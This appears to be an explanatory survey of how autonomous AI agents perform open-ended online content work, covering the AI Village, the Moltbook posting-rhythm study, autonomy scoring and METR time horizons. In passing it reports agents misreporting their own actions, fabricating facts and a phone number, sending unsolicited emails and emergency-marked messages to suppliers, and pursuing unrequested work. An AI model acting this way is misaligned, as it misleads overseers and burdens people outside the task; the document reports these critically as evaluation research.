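# Autonomous AI agents on open-ended online content work: how far they get and how this is measured

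## What AI agents are and what online content work demands of them

An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, browsing the web, posting online or sending email. On its own, a language model takes in text (and now usually images) and produces text. When the model is used as a chatbot, a person reads that text and decides what to do about it. In an agent, software carries out the action the text specifies, shows the model the result and prompts it for the next action. This loop can continue for hours or months.

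Since 2025, several groups have given agents goals that a web editor or small publisher used to handle, such as building a site, running a newsletter or joining a discussion. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent up, gives it accounts and a goal, and can switch it off. How far the agents get is hard to establish because the work has no defined end and much of it is done in front of real people.

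### How an agent works

Textbooks define an agent broadly, as anything that can perceive its environment and act on it, which includes chess engines and self-driving cars. People now mostly use the word more narrowly, for systems in which the model itself chooses which actions to take and in what order (*Inference after coding agents*, 2026). If a programmer has fixed the sequence beforehand, the system is a workflow. For example, a program that prompts a model for an article every Monday and posts the result is a workflow, whereas an agent with the goal of running a newsletter might write an article on Monday or repair the sign-up form instead.

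The difference comes from a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, break it into three steps: plan how to make progress, act with the available tools, observe the outcome, and repeat. (They add that "plan" here only means output that we would call planning if a person had produced it. "Choose" and "forget" deserve the same reading.)

The AI Village, an experiment in which a group of agents has pursued goals on the open internet since April 2025, runs on this loop. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith) describes a single turn. The Village's server sends the model a prompt containing all the material it will work from: an explanation of its situation, a list of tools, its own notes, and the latest messages and actions. The model replies in a fixed format that picks a tool, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the other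 agents. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot of the agent's computer, and includes it in the next prompt. Pressing a "publish" button therefore takes one turn if the button works, but if nothing happens, the agent may need a dozen more to find out why.

The scaffold is all the software around the model. It supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs the model step after step. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the program that executes the run, but that the distinction fails because real systems keep reassembling those parts while they run. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Models play Pokémon games far better, for example, with scaffolds built just for those games.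 One reason Binksmith gives for keeping the Village's scaffold general is that a specialised one makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the programmer's.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds that in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, three well-known scaffolds, the loop ends when the model delivers a result instead of calling another tool. The Village's loop keeps going. Ending the loop at delivery fits a newsletter badly, because a newsletter has no final delivery.

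That makes memory a problem, because a model carries nothing over from one run to the next, and within a run it can take in only a limited amount of text, called the context window. An agent's memory is therefore a set of written notes that the scaffold puts back into the prompt. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts a Village agent to write down what to keep. The new entry goes at the end of the existing notes, and the agent starts a new session with those notes in its prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to condense them. It can also query a search tool, in which another model reads the old transcripts and answers.

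Agents lose information when they rewrite their notes. An agent whose notes no longer mention its Twitter account may never tweet again. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes a failure that is harder to spot. A note such as "that issue has been resolved" survives several rewrites but the doubts that once went with it do not, so the agent treats the matter as closed in later sessions.

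An operator can also run several agents and let them share a chat, as the Village does. Each agent's messages then appear in the others' prompts, so the agents can divide the work and catch one another's mistakes. But if one agent makes a false statement, all the others can come to rely on it.

### Screens and programming interfaces

An agent can operate software in two ways. It can use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, which is called computer use, or it can use a programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), computer use works with almost any software, including programs with no usable API, but the effect of a click depends on window layout, timing and any notification that has just appeared. API calls are precise but not always available.

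*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen-based agents with agents restricted to typed commands on the same 440 desktop tasks, with the same starting states and checks. The best screen-based agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best typed-command agent, running the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. Much of that gap came from missing commands. When the researchers added them, the typed-command success rate rose to 69.3%, but this is an upper limit because they used the tests themselves to find what was missing. On the web browser tasks, which are the closest to content work, the success rate was 88.2% for screen-based control and 35.3% for typed commands.

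Working through the screen is slower than using commands. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent using commands averaged 141 seconds per task, while two screen-based agents averaged 288 and 622 seconds.

By November 2026, it seemed to matter less whether an agent worked through a screen or an API. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran the same model both ways on four sets of tasks, and the scores stayed within four points of each other. The tasks were navigation and picking out objects in images and video, which differ from working in a blog editor. Still, Aggarwal and Welleck recall that two years earlier agents had trouble clicking precisely. Much of the field evidence on content work dates from 2025, partway through that change, and a good share of the failures in it are misclicks.

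### The work, and one newsletter

Online content work comes in three kinds, each with different demands. Building a website is largely programming, plus getting the result onto a server. Software can check much of this work, such as whether a page loads or a form submits, and Reid and colleagues think agents do well at programming because errors surface quickly there. Producing and publishing content means repeatedly making articles, audio or video for an audience, and no program can test whether an essay was worth reading. Taking part in discussions means dealing with other people, who reply when they like and may be wrong or hostile. The agent also has to judge whether a reply is wanted at all.

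Starting a newsletter involves all three. On 17 November 2025 AI Digest, the charity behind the Village, gave each of its agents a week, or perhaps two, to open a blog on the newsletter platform Substack, write on any topic, respond to other bloggers and find an audience. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) summarises what happened. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors, so the details below are probable rather than certain.

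*Opening an account* takes an email address, sometimes a phone number, and a way past CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to keep programs out. Village agents start with a Google account they can use to sign in elsewhere, but most of them still ran into CAPTCHAs, verification loops or missing sign-in buttons. An agent then has to keep track of its credentials. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent publish an iPhone app. The agent lost track of login details they had given it at the start, and it made up a phone number for Apple's form.

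*Choosing a subject* is a judgement the agent can't check for weeks. It needs some idea of what other people already write and who might read another newsletter. Two of the Claude agents chose AI consciousness, and GPT-5.1 chose measurement and telemetry.

*Writing* is the step closest to what a language model already does, but the agent must also get facts right and stay consistent with earlier work. To write an article about real events, it has to open and read sources. The fifth issue of a publication has to fit the first four, which the agent knows only through its notes or by rereading them.

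*Publishing* means using an editor designed for people, with its formatting menus, images and settings, and then checking the page as a reader would see it. Seven agents had published their first posts by the first evening. GPT-5.1's post appeared on its profile, but its direct address returned a "not found" error, which an agent would miss if it stopped after clicking "publish". Kapoor and colleagues also describe a February 2026 test in which Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, had agents try to move an article from Google Docs to Substack. The agents completed part of the task but had trouble with basic operations on the screen.

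*Answering readers* requires the agent to check for comments, which nothing in the loop guarantees it will do, and to tell curious readers from spammers. For security, it must also keep comments separate from the operator's instructions, since both enter the prompt as text. In November 2025, several readers wanted to argue about whether the agents were conscious, and the agents debated them.

*Reading the figures* is harder than it sounds. That month, the agents were telling a story on other people's blogs about an analytics dashboard that had shown one visitor when the real number was 121. An agent that believed the dashboard would have concluded that nobody was interested.

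*Adjusting* then means changing the subject, length or schedule based on little evidence, often from a few dozen readers, without forgetting the goal. (Several Village agents left their blogs for days to help another agent repair a configuration file.) The agent then writes the next issue and repeats most of the steps.

### Benchmarks and field deployments

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed starting point and scoring method, so that different models face the same test. WebArena, which *Beyond Task Success* (2026) lists among the early benchmarks for agents, runs on copies of websites that the testers host themselves. The more recent OSWorld 2.0 has 108 office tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes earlier tests as mostly short and narrow, while its own tasks take hundreds of steps across several applications. The tests are still tightly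 controlled. In the set-up that *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes, agents work in a standard virtual machine with mock websites, a second model plays the user when a task needs one, and a program scores the outcome.

A field deployment puts an agent on the live internet with real accounts, audiences or money, and nobody can reset that environment. A benchmark for newsletter work could check that a post with the right title and three working links exists on a mock platform, but it could not include real subscribers who might lose interest after a few weeks.

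Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities in some ways and understate them in others. Scores can be too high because a task specified precisely enough to score is also specified precisely enough to train on, and because test questions leak into training data. Scores can be too low because a run can fail over a CAPTCHA or a request limit that has little to do with the ability being tested, and because nobody can afford to spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks. Their own agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, built and submitted an iPhone app for $25, but checking on Apple's review over ten days brought the total to about $1,000. The agent needed help once, with something a better agent would have handled alone.

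That run shows the app could be done, but it shows very little about how often further attempts would work. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that differences between runs can exceed differences between agents, that the internet changes from month to month, and that each time a person steps in, it gets harder to say whose achievement the result is. A benchmark is better for comparing two models, but it is hard to see what could replace real-world runs for finding out what happens when a form requires a phone number the agent doesn't have.

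Field deployments also take up other people's time. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, objected in May to an experiment in which an agent tried to undo its own mistakes by sending suppliers emails marked as emergencies. He wants a person to stay in the loop for any outgoing action that affects others.

### The AI Village

The Village is among the longest-running field deployments and has covered all three kinds of work. Each agent has its own Linux computer with full internet access, a Google account for mail and documents, an account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a place in the shared chat. AI Digest posts a goal in the chat and then, as of June 2026, typically sends one to four steering messages a week. In the first months, any viewer could also write in the chat, and viewers helped, distracted and sometimes trolled the agents. AI Digest closed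 the chat to viewers during the summer of 2025. Agents must now request approval before they contact strangers.

The AI Village, run by AI Digest, began with four agents running two hours every weekday. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that AI Digest gave 19 models 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each between April and December 2025. By Kozobarich's count, the Village later grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 1.14 million recorded turns of computer use.

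Tekofsky calls the Village's episodes existence proofs, and there are fairly serious reasons to interpret them cautiously. The Village has only one instance of each model, with one accumulated memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote so many supposed interface errors into its notes that it came to treat its own misclicks as bugs, and it is unknown whether a fresh copy would have done the same. The agents also affect one another. The whole group lost more than eight hours because of one thing OpenAI's o3 made up, so a strong model's record may partly reflect the agents it worked with. In a few trials, one agent working alone typically did about as well as the whole Village.

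There is also no control, and the models, working hours, chat rules and scaffold all changed over the months, which makes it hard to compare early agents with late ones. The scaffold is probably not holding the agents back much. AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code for four months and noticed no major difference. Agents also misread their screens and misreport what they did, so AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's account as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

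## Autonomy: how much of the work is the agent's own

Autonomy is the degree to which the agent, rather than a person, decides and carries out the steps of the work. Readers usually can't see it. A newsletter from an agent that its operator has ignored since setting it up can look like one from an agent whose operator dictates every headline.

People also use "autonomy" to mean four things: what an agent could do without help, what its operator and the sites it uses allow it to do, what it does in practice, and who chose its aim and character. An agent can have a lot of one kind of autonomy and very little of another.

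### Where the four come apart

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes an agent called Tom that wrote Wikipedia articles until the site blocked it from editing. Tom claimed in a blog post to have chosen the articles itself. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because an operator could have suggested the articles in a private chat.

The agents in the AI Village were free to pursue the goals AI Digest gave them, but Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 instead spent weeks on spreadsheets nobody had asked for. In a sense this was some of the most autonomous work in the Village, so a high degree of autonomy is not an achievement in itself.

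For the 2025 holidays, AI Digest prompted the agents to carry out "acts of kindness". The agents themselves chose how to do this, and one of the things they did was send thank-you emails that nobody had requested. Some recipients regarded these as spam. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send people unsolicited messages, though they are still able to.

An agent's personality may come from the author of a template rather than from its operator. Many of the agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, run on the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, which keeps a description of the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md and loads it at every start. According to Lewis, the template for that file begins: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Both the operator and the agent can edit the file. If neither changes those lines and the agent posts about who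 it is becoming, the topic probably came from the template's author.

### Scoring autonomy from code

Permission is the easiest of the four to measure, because much of it is visible in the scaffold's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring agents by reading that code instead of watching them run, which costs less and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage during the evaluation. The paper defines autonomy as the ability to implement decisions without human oversight, and scores five attributes at three levels each. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, determine how much an agent can affect, and the other three determine how far people can direct and watch it.

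| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | A fixed set of tools | Any code the agent writes |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A sealed container that protects the host machine | Both the internet and the host machine |
| Order of steps | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with a cap on the number of rounds | Flexible, with no cap |
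| Human involvement | Agent always consults a person | Agent consults a person about when to stop | Agent never consults a person |
| Monitoring | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some of these levels depend on a single setting. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, the human_input_mode parameter can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent asks for input after every step, while with "never", it doesn't wait for anyone once it has started.

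Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight reached the highest level for actions and seven for human involvement. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools that the framework's settings don't reveal. Most developers had kept AutoGen's defaults, so whoever writes the defaults has much influence over how closely people supervise agents.

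Human involvement was hard to rank. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, but do not answer the question. In some applications, one agent consulted the user while the others continued without asking.

Code also doesn't show most of what happens after launch. Suppose a newsletter agent's code contains the setting "never", which lets it publish without anyone's approval. Its operator may still message it every morning with the day's subject, and someone reading the code couldn't tell. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses how agents respond to users' input and behaviour that appears only in use. Their scores also leave out the agent's goals.

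### The Moltbook study

Moltbook is a site similar to Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days of its launch, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers at Wiz found that the database of the forum Moltbook was unprotected and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind its claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone who held an agent's key could post in its name. Li used public data to try to work out which agents had been acting on their own.

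The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals. Each time, the scaffold prompts the model to work through a checklist. On Moltbook, the agent read the feed, perhaps commented or posted, and then went idle until the next heartbeat. At launch, Moltbook's instructions were to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent running on its timer would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person telling it to post at other moments would make the intervals less even.

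Li measured how evenly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, doesn't depend on how often an account posts, so an agent that posts every half hour and one that posts every six hours can both score close to zero.

An account with gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes has a mean gap of 30 minutes. The gaps differ from the mean by 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the mean squared difference is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The coefficient of variation is 0.71 / 30, or about 0.02. An account with gaps of 5, 240, 12 and 600 minutes has a mean of about 214, a standard deviation of about 242 and a coefficient of about 1.1.

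Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. The latest version of the study, dated 12 February 2026, covers 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted the five times required for classification. Of those, 54.8% were classed as human-influenced, 15.3% as autonomous and 29.9% as ambiguous. The other 82% of all agents in the study remain unclassified.

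Li then traced six themes that had made headlines by using keywords to find the earliest post on each and checking the posting rhythm of the account behind it. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts (above 1.0). The first anti-human post came from an account in the ambiguous range (0.88). Li attributes that theme to people as well, because its share of posts fell about sevenfold after a shutdown that forced operators to reconnect their agents. The abstract attributes all four themes to people on the basis of irregular timing, but this is true of only three. Agents' talk of "my human" echoed Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The origin of a supposed secret language remained unclear.

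None of the six themes began with an account that the study classed as autonomous, but this is weak evidence because Li could classify only four of the six originating accounts by timing, and just 15.3% of all classified accounts were autonomous. Four classified accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The keywords are also loose. "Humans are" counts as a marker of anti-human content, so a post saying that humans are kind would qualify. The coefficient describes an account's habits over days, so it can't show whether a person prompted a particular post.

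### Does a regular rhythm mean an autonomous agent?

Regular posting intervals are good evidence of a timer, but a person could still have written the posts. According to *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, security firm Zenity Labs' account of its tests on the forum, an operator can give an OpenClaw agent the exact wording of a post to publish and can schedule posts at regular intervals. An account run this way would score near zero, and Li's method would class it as autonomous. Li accepts that operators could imitate a heartbeat but thinks they would lose flexibility.

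Operators also shape the agent's work without any such trick. According to OpenClaw's documentation, they can replace the standard heartbeat prompt with their own, which the scaffold sends to the model word for word at every heartbeat.

On Moltbook, much of the agents' checklist came from the platform, which largely determined how often and where they posted, even though many may have had nobody typing to them. Agents fetched a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and followed it, so whoever edited that file could change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared archived copies of the file with activity on the forum. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the file and told agents not to post just because it had been a while. Daily posts fell by 48%, although the data end only four days after the first archived copy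 of the new file. Every posting example in the instructions used the community called "general", and 63.4% of posts went there.

The four busiest commenters show the difference between automatic and autonomous even more clearly. They produced 32% of the comments that Li first collected, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four, though the accounts' comments varied enough to leave some doubt. If so, the posting was fully automatic, but the campaign was entirely that person's idea.

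### Does an irregular rhythm mean a person?

The heartbeat sets when an agent wakes, but not when it posts. Zenity Labs reports that Moltbook presented its heartbeat file to agents as a reminder rather than a strict rule, and suggested posting "when you have something to share".

Suppose an agent posts at random on a share *p* of its beats, independently each time. The gaps between its posts then follow a geometric distribution, whose coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on one beat in ten scores about 0.95, just short of the human-influenced class, even with no person involved. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its beats. Real agents don't post purely at random, but the autonomous class probably misses most agents that wake on schedule and often decide against posting.

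Technical interruptions raise the score further. OpenClaw's documentation lists several: operators can restrict the heartbeat to certain hours, the scaffold skips a heartbeat when the agent is busy, and a finished background task can trigger an extra one. Closing a laptop overnight would have a similar effect.

Changes to Moltbook itself could also make an agent look human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers, the platform shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check, with 12 gaps of four hours before the change and 240 gaps of half an hour after it, would have a coefficient of about 1.1. Li's study would therefore class it as human-influenced, even though it had followed the new instructions exactly.

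There is also direct evidence that machines can act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and found 99 of them irregular, with median gaps under four minutes. Their figure isn't strictly comparable with Li's because they counted comments as well as posts and used a threshold of 0.7. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person working by hand, though a person may have written the script.

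Lewis similarly uses speed to identify machine-written comments by an agent called Dominus. One 601-character comment appeared 0.43 seconds after the previous one, too soon for a person to have typed it live, but an operator could still have told Dominus what to take an interest in.

### The shutdown as a test

Li defends the method mainly with evidence from Moltbook's shutdown. The site went offline after the security breach and had cancelled every agent's login when it restarted on 3 February, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, as one would expect if the coefficient detects people.

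This explanation has several problems. The 36.9% comes from an earlier version of the study, and the figure in the latest version is 54.8%. Li also reports that 47.9% of accounts were autonomous between 3 and 6 February, the highest share in the whole period, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators did. The two explanations contradict each other. And if Moltbook had cancelled every login, no agent could have returned without a person's help.

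The shutdown also distorts the coefficient. Li says it lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart. Either length would leave one very long gap in the record of any account that posted both before and after the shutdown, and the procedure Li describes has no step for removing that gap. An account that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for the full fortnight would score just over 1.0 with a 44-hour gap, and more with a 68-hour one. When Li measured 7 to 10 February separately, well clear of the shutdown, 39.3% of accounts were classified as autonomous, though shorter windows also tend to make accounts look more regular.

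The results changed a lot between versions. In the version from five days before the latest one, Li classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. The later version covers more days, leaves comments out of the timing and requires five posts instead of three. In the earlier version, irregular accounts more often belonged to Twitter profiles with no followers, and their posts contained more signs of human prompting, such as promotional language. Both patterns suggested that people were behind the irregular accounts, and both disappeared in the later version. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be right, but without these patterns, the main support for the method is the shutdown.

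Li did the work in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Li also acknowledges having no set of posts whose origin is known. It still seems very likely that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, because the database was open and posts were easy to dictate. But 54.8% is a poor estimate of the share of agents that people directed.

### Closing the AI Village chat

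Public instructions make it much easier to tell whose idea something was. The AI Village publishes its chat logs, so anyone can look up what people told the agents.

While the chat was open to viewers, the viewers helped the agents raise about $2,000 for charity and bring 23 people to a live event in Dolores Park, San Francisco. AI Digest closed the chat midway through the next goal, a competition to sell merchandise. Tekofsky calls three results from after the closure "almost fully autonomous": $200 in merchandise sales (some of which may predate the closure), 39 participants for an experiment the agents had designed, and 98 newsletter subscribers.

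They show that the agents could keep working without a crowd of advisers, but they are a poor measure of how much the advice had helped, because the goals, models and working hours had also changed.

Closing the chat removed only one kind of human involvement. AI Digest still chose the goals, and it stepped in when agents seemed to give up or ran into serious technical trouble. During the experiment, it intervened to keep the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

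The viewers could no longer advise the agents, but often served as their audience and customers. A new newsletter normally has to find its first readers among strangers, whereas these agents already had a following of people who came to watch AI agents try things. It is unclear how many of the 98 subscribers came from that following. The agents may have written and published every post themselves and still owed much of their readership to AI Digest. A harder test would be to have an agent start a newsletter under an unknown name, with no well-known project behind it.

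## Task length: what it means for an agent to work for hours or months

An agent that started a newsletter under an unknown name would probably need months to find readers, but it would spend most of that time waiting for the next issue to fall due or for somebody to reply. Suppose it publishes one issue a week for six months. A skilled person might need five hours per issue, or 130 hours of human time in total. The agent might take 20 minutes per issue, or less than nine hours of running time. The calendar time is six months. Saying that an agent "worked for six months" could refer to any of these three measures, so it helps to distinguish them.

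Running time is a poor guide to a task's difficulty, because an agent that runs for a long time may just be slow or stuck. In an example from *Beyond Task Success*, GPT-6.1 Sol solved a task in three steps, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed 15. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra averages about 40 minutes per task on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes and scores lower.

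Calendar time depends largely on other people. In Kapoor and colleagues' test, for example, a better model could have done little to shorten Apple's review of the iPhone app.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of task length is based on how long tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, timed by human experts, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

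The current set has 228 tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). They take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result of each one.

To measure how long a task takes humans, METR pays professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

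METR runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2. The formula still depends on the logarithm of task time, because (*t*/*h*)ᵏ equals e to the power *k*(ln *t* − ln *h*). Only ratios of times therefore matter, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to 20.

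Two published points determine the whole curve. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, includes a report by tdo that METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, so *h* is 137 minutes. For P to be 0.8 at 25 minutes, (25/137)ᵏ must equal 0.25, so *k* = ln 0.25 / ln(25/137), or about 0.815.

A 40-hour task lasts 2,400 minutes, or 17.5 times GPT-5's horizon. Since 17.5 to the power 0.815 is about 10.3, the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 10.3), or about 9%.

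This is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. The answer also depends heavily on *k*. In March, METR (2026) explained that the fitted curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to make it too shallow. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to GPT-5, its horizons would be 89 and 50 minutes, *k* would be 2.4, and its predicted success on the 40-hour task would be about 0.04%. Neither this estimate nor the earlier one is reliable enough for planning a 40-hour project.

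An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The newest estimates and the 16-hour limit

In January 2026, METR used its enlarged set of tasks to estimate a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, mainly because the tasks had changed.

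*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's trend as a rise from four seconds in 2019 to more than 16 hours in 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Just 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. If a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

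METR (2026) has since relied on other evidence as well, basing the main conclusion of its Claude Mythos 5.2 evaluation on a model-training task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons changed much more. For instance, METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and accounting for these raised horizons by 28–47%. However, METR thinks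 its human times are probably too long, which would overstate horizons, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

Increasing human time by the same factor may not always increase difficulty for an AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Fithian is right, the 9% in the GPT-5 example is probably too high, because the flat stretch makes the fitted curve too shallow for long tasks.

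### Do small errors compound?

A common explanation for why long tasks are hard is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get 100 steps in a row right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on *OSWorld 2.0*. At 99% per call, it would complete a run of that length without an error 4% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a less than 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance doesn't fall below 50% until the task reaches 693 steps.

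*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats this calculation as a baseline for comparison, not a description of real agents. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

Errors often aren't independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred so badly that it gets every step wrong, and does the other 99 perfectly. It still gets 99% of its steps right, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. GPT-5 either always or never solved many of METR's tasks, which suggests that real failures cluster to some extent.

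Accuracy can also change during a run. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers varied the number of mistakes in a model's previous answers, then tested it at the same point in the task. The model was more accurate when those answers contained fewer mistakes. An uncorrected early error can therefore do more damage than the simple formula predicts.

Repairing mistakes could make a bigger difference. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks. Some content work allows such repairs. An agent can fix a broken link after publishing a post, but it can't take back an email to 500 subscribers.

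Agents don't seem to make much use of the opportunity to correct their mistakes. In the June 2026 tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them, even though they failed most of their tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and checking were more common causes than errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong thing.

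Qian also found that 15.3% of the 150 verdicts were wrong, either because the scoring program had rejected a valid result or because the task was broken. Grading errors can also compound. OSWorld 2.0 tasks average about 27 checkpoints. If each checkpoint wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that did everything right would still fail about 24% of its tasks.

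### What long tasks add to a chain of short ones

An agent may score low on long tasks because small chances of failure compound across steps, because the individual steps are harder, or because the length of the run itself causes failures. To separate these causes, Peng and colleagues propose testing an agent on each stage of a task from a correct starting point, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the result with how often the agent completes the whole task.

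In their example, an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, so it should complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, compounding can't account for the difference. They call the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expected rate to the actual rate the horizon residual, here ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero would mean the agent did as well on the long task as expected from its results on the parts. A positive residual shows that something else is wrong, but it takes further experiments to find out what.

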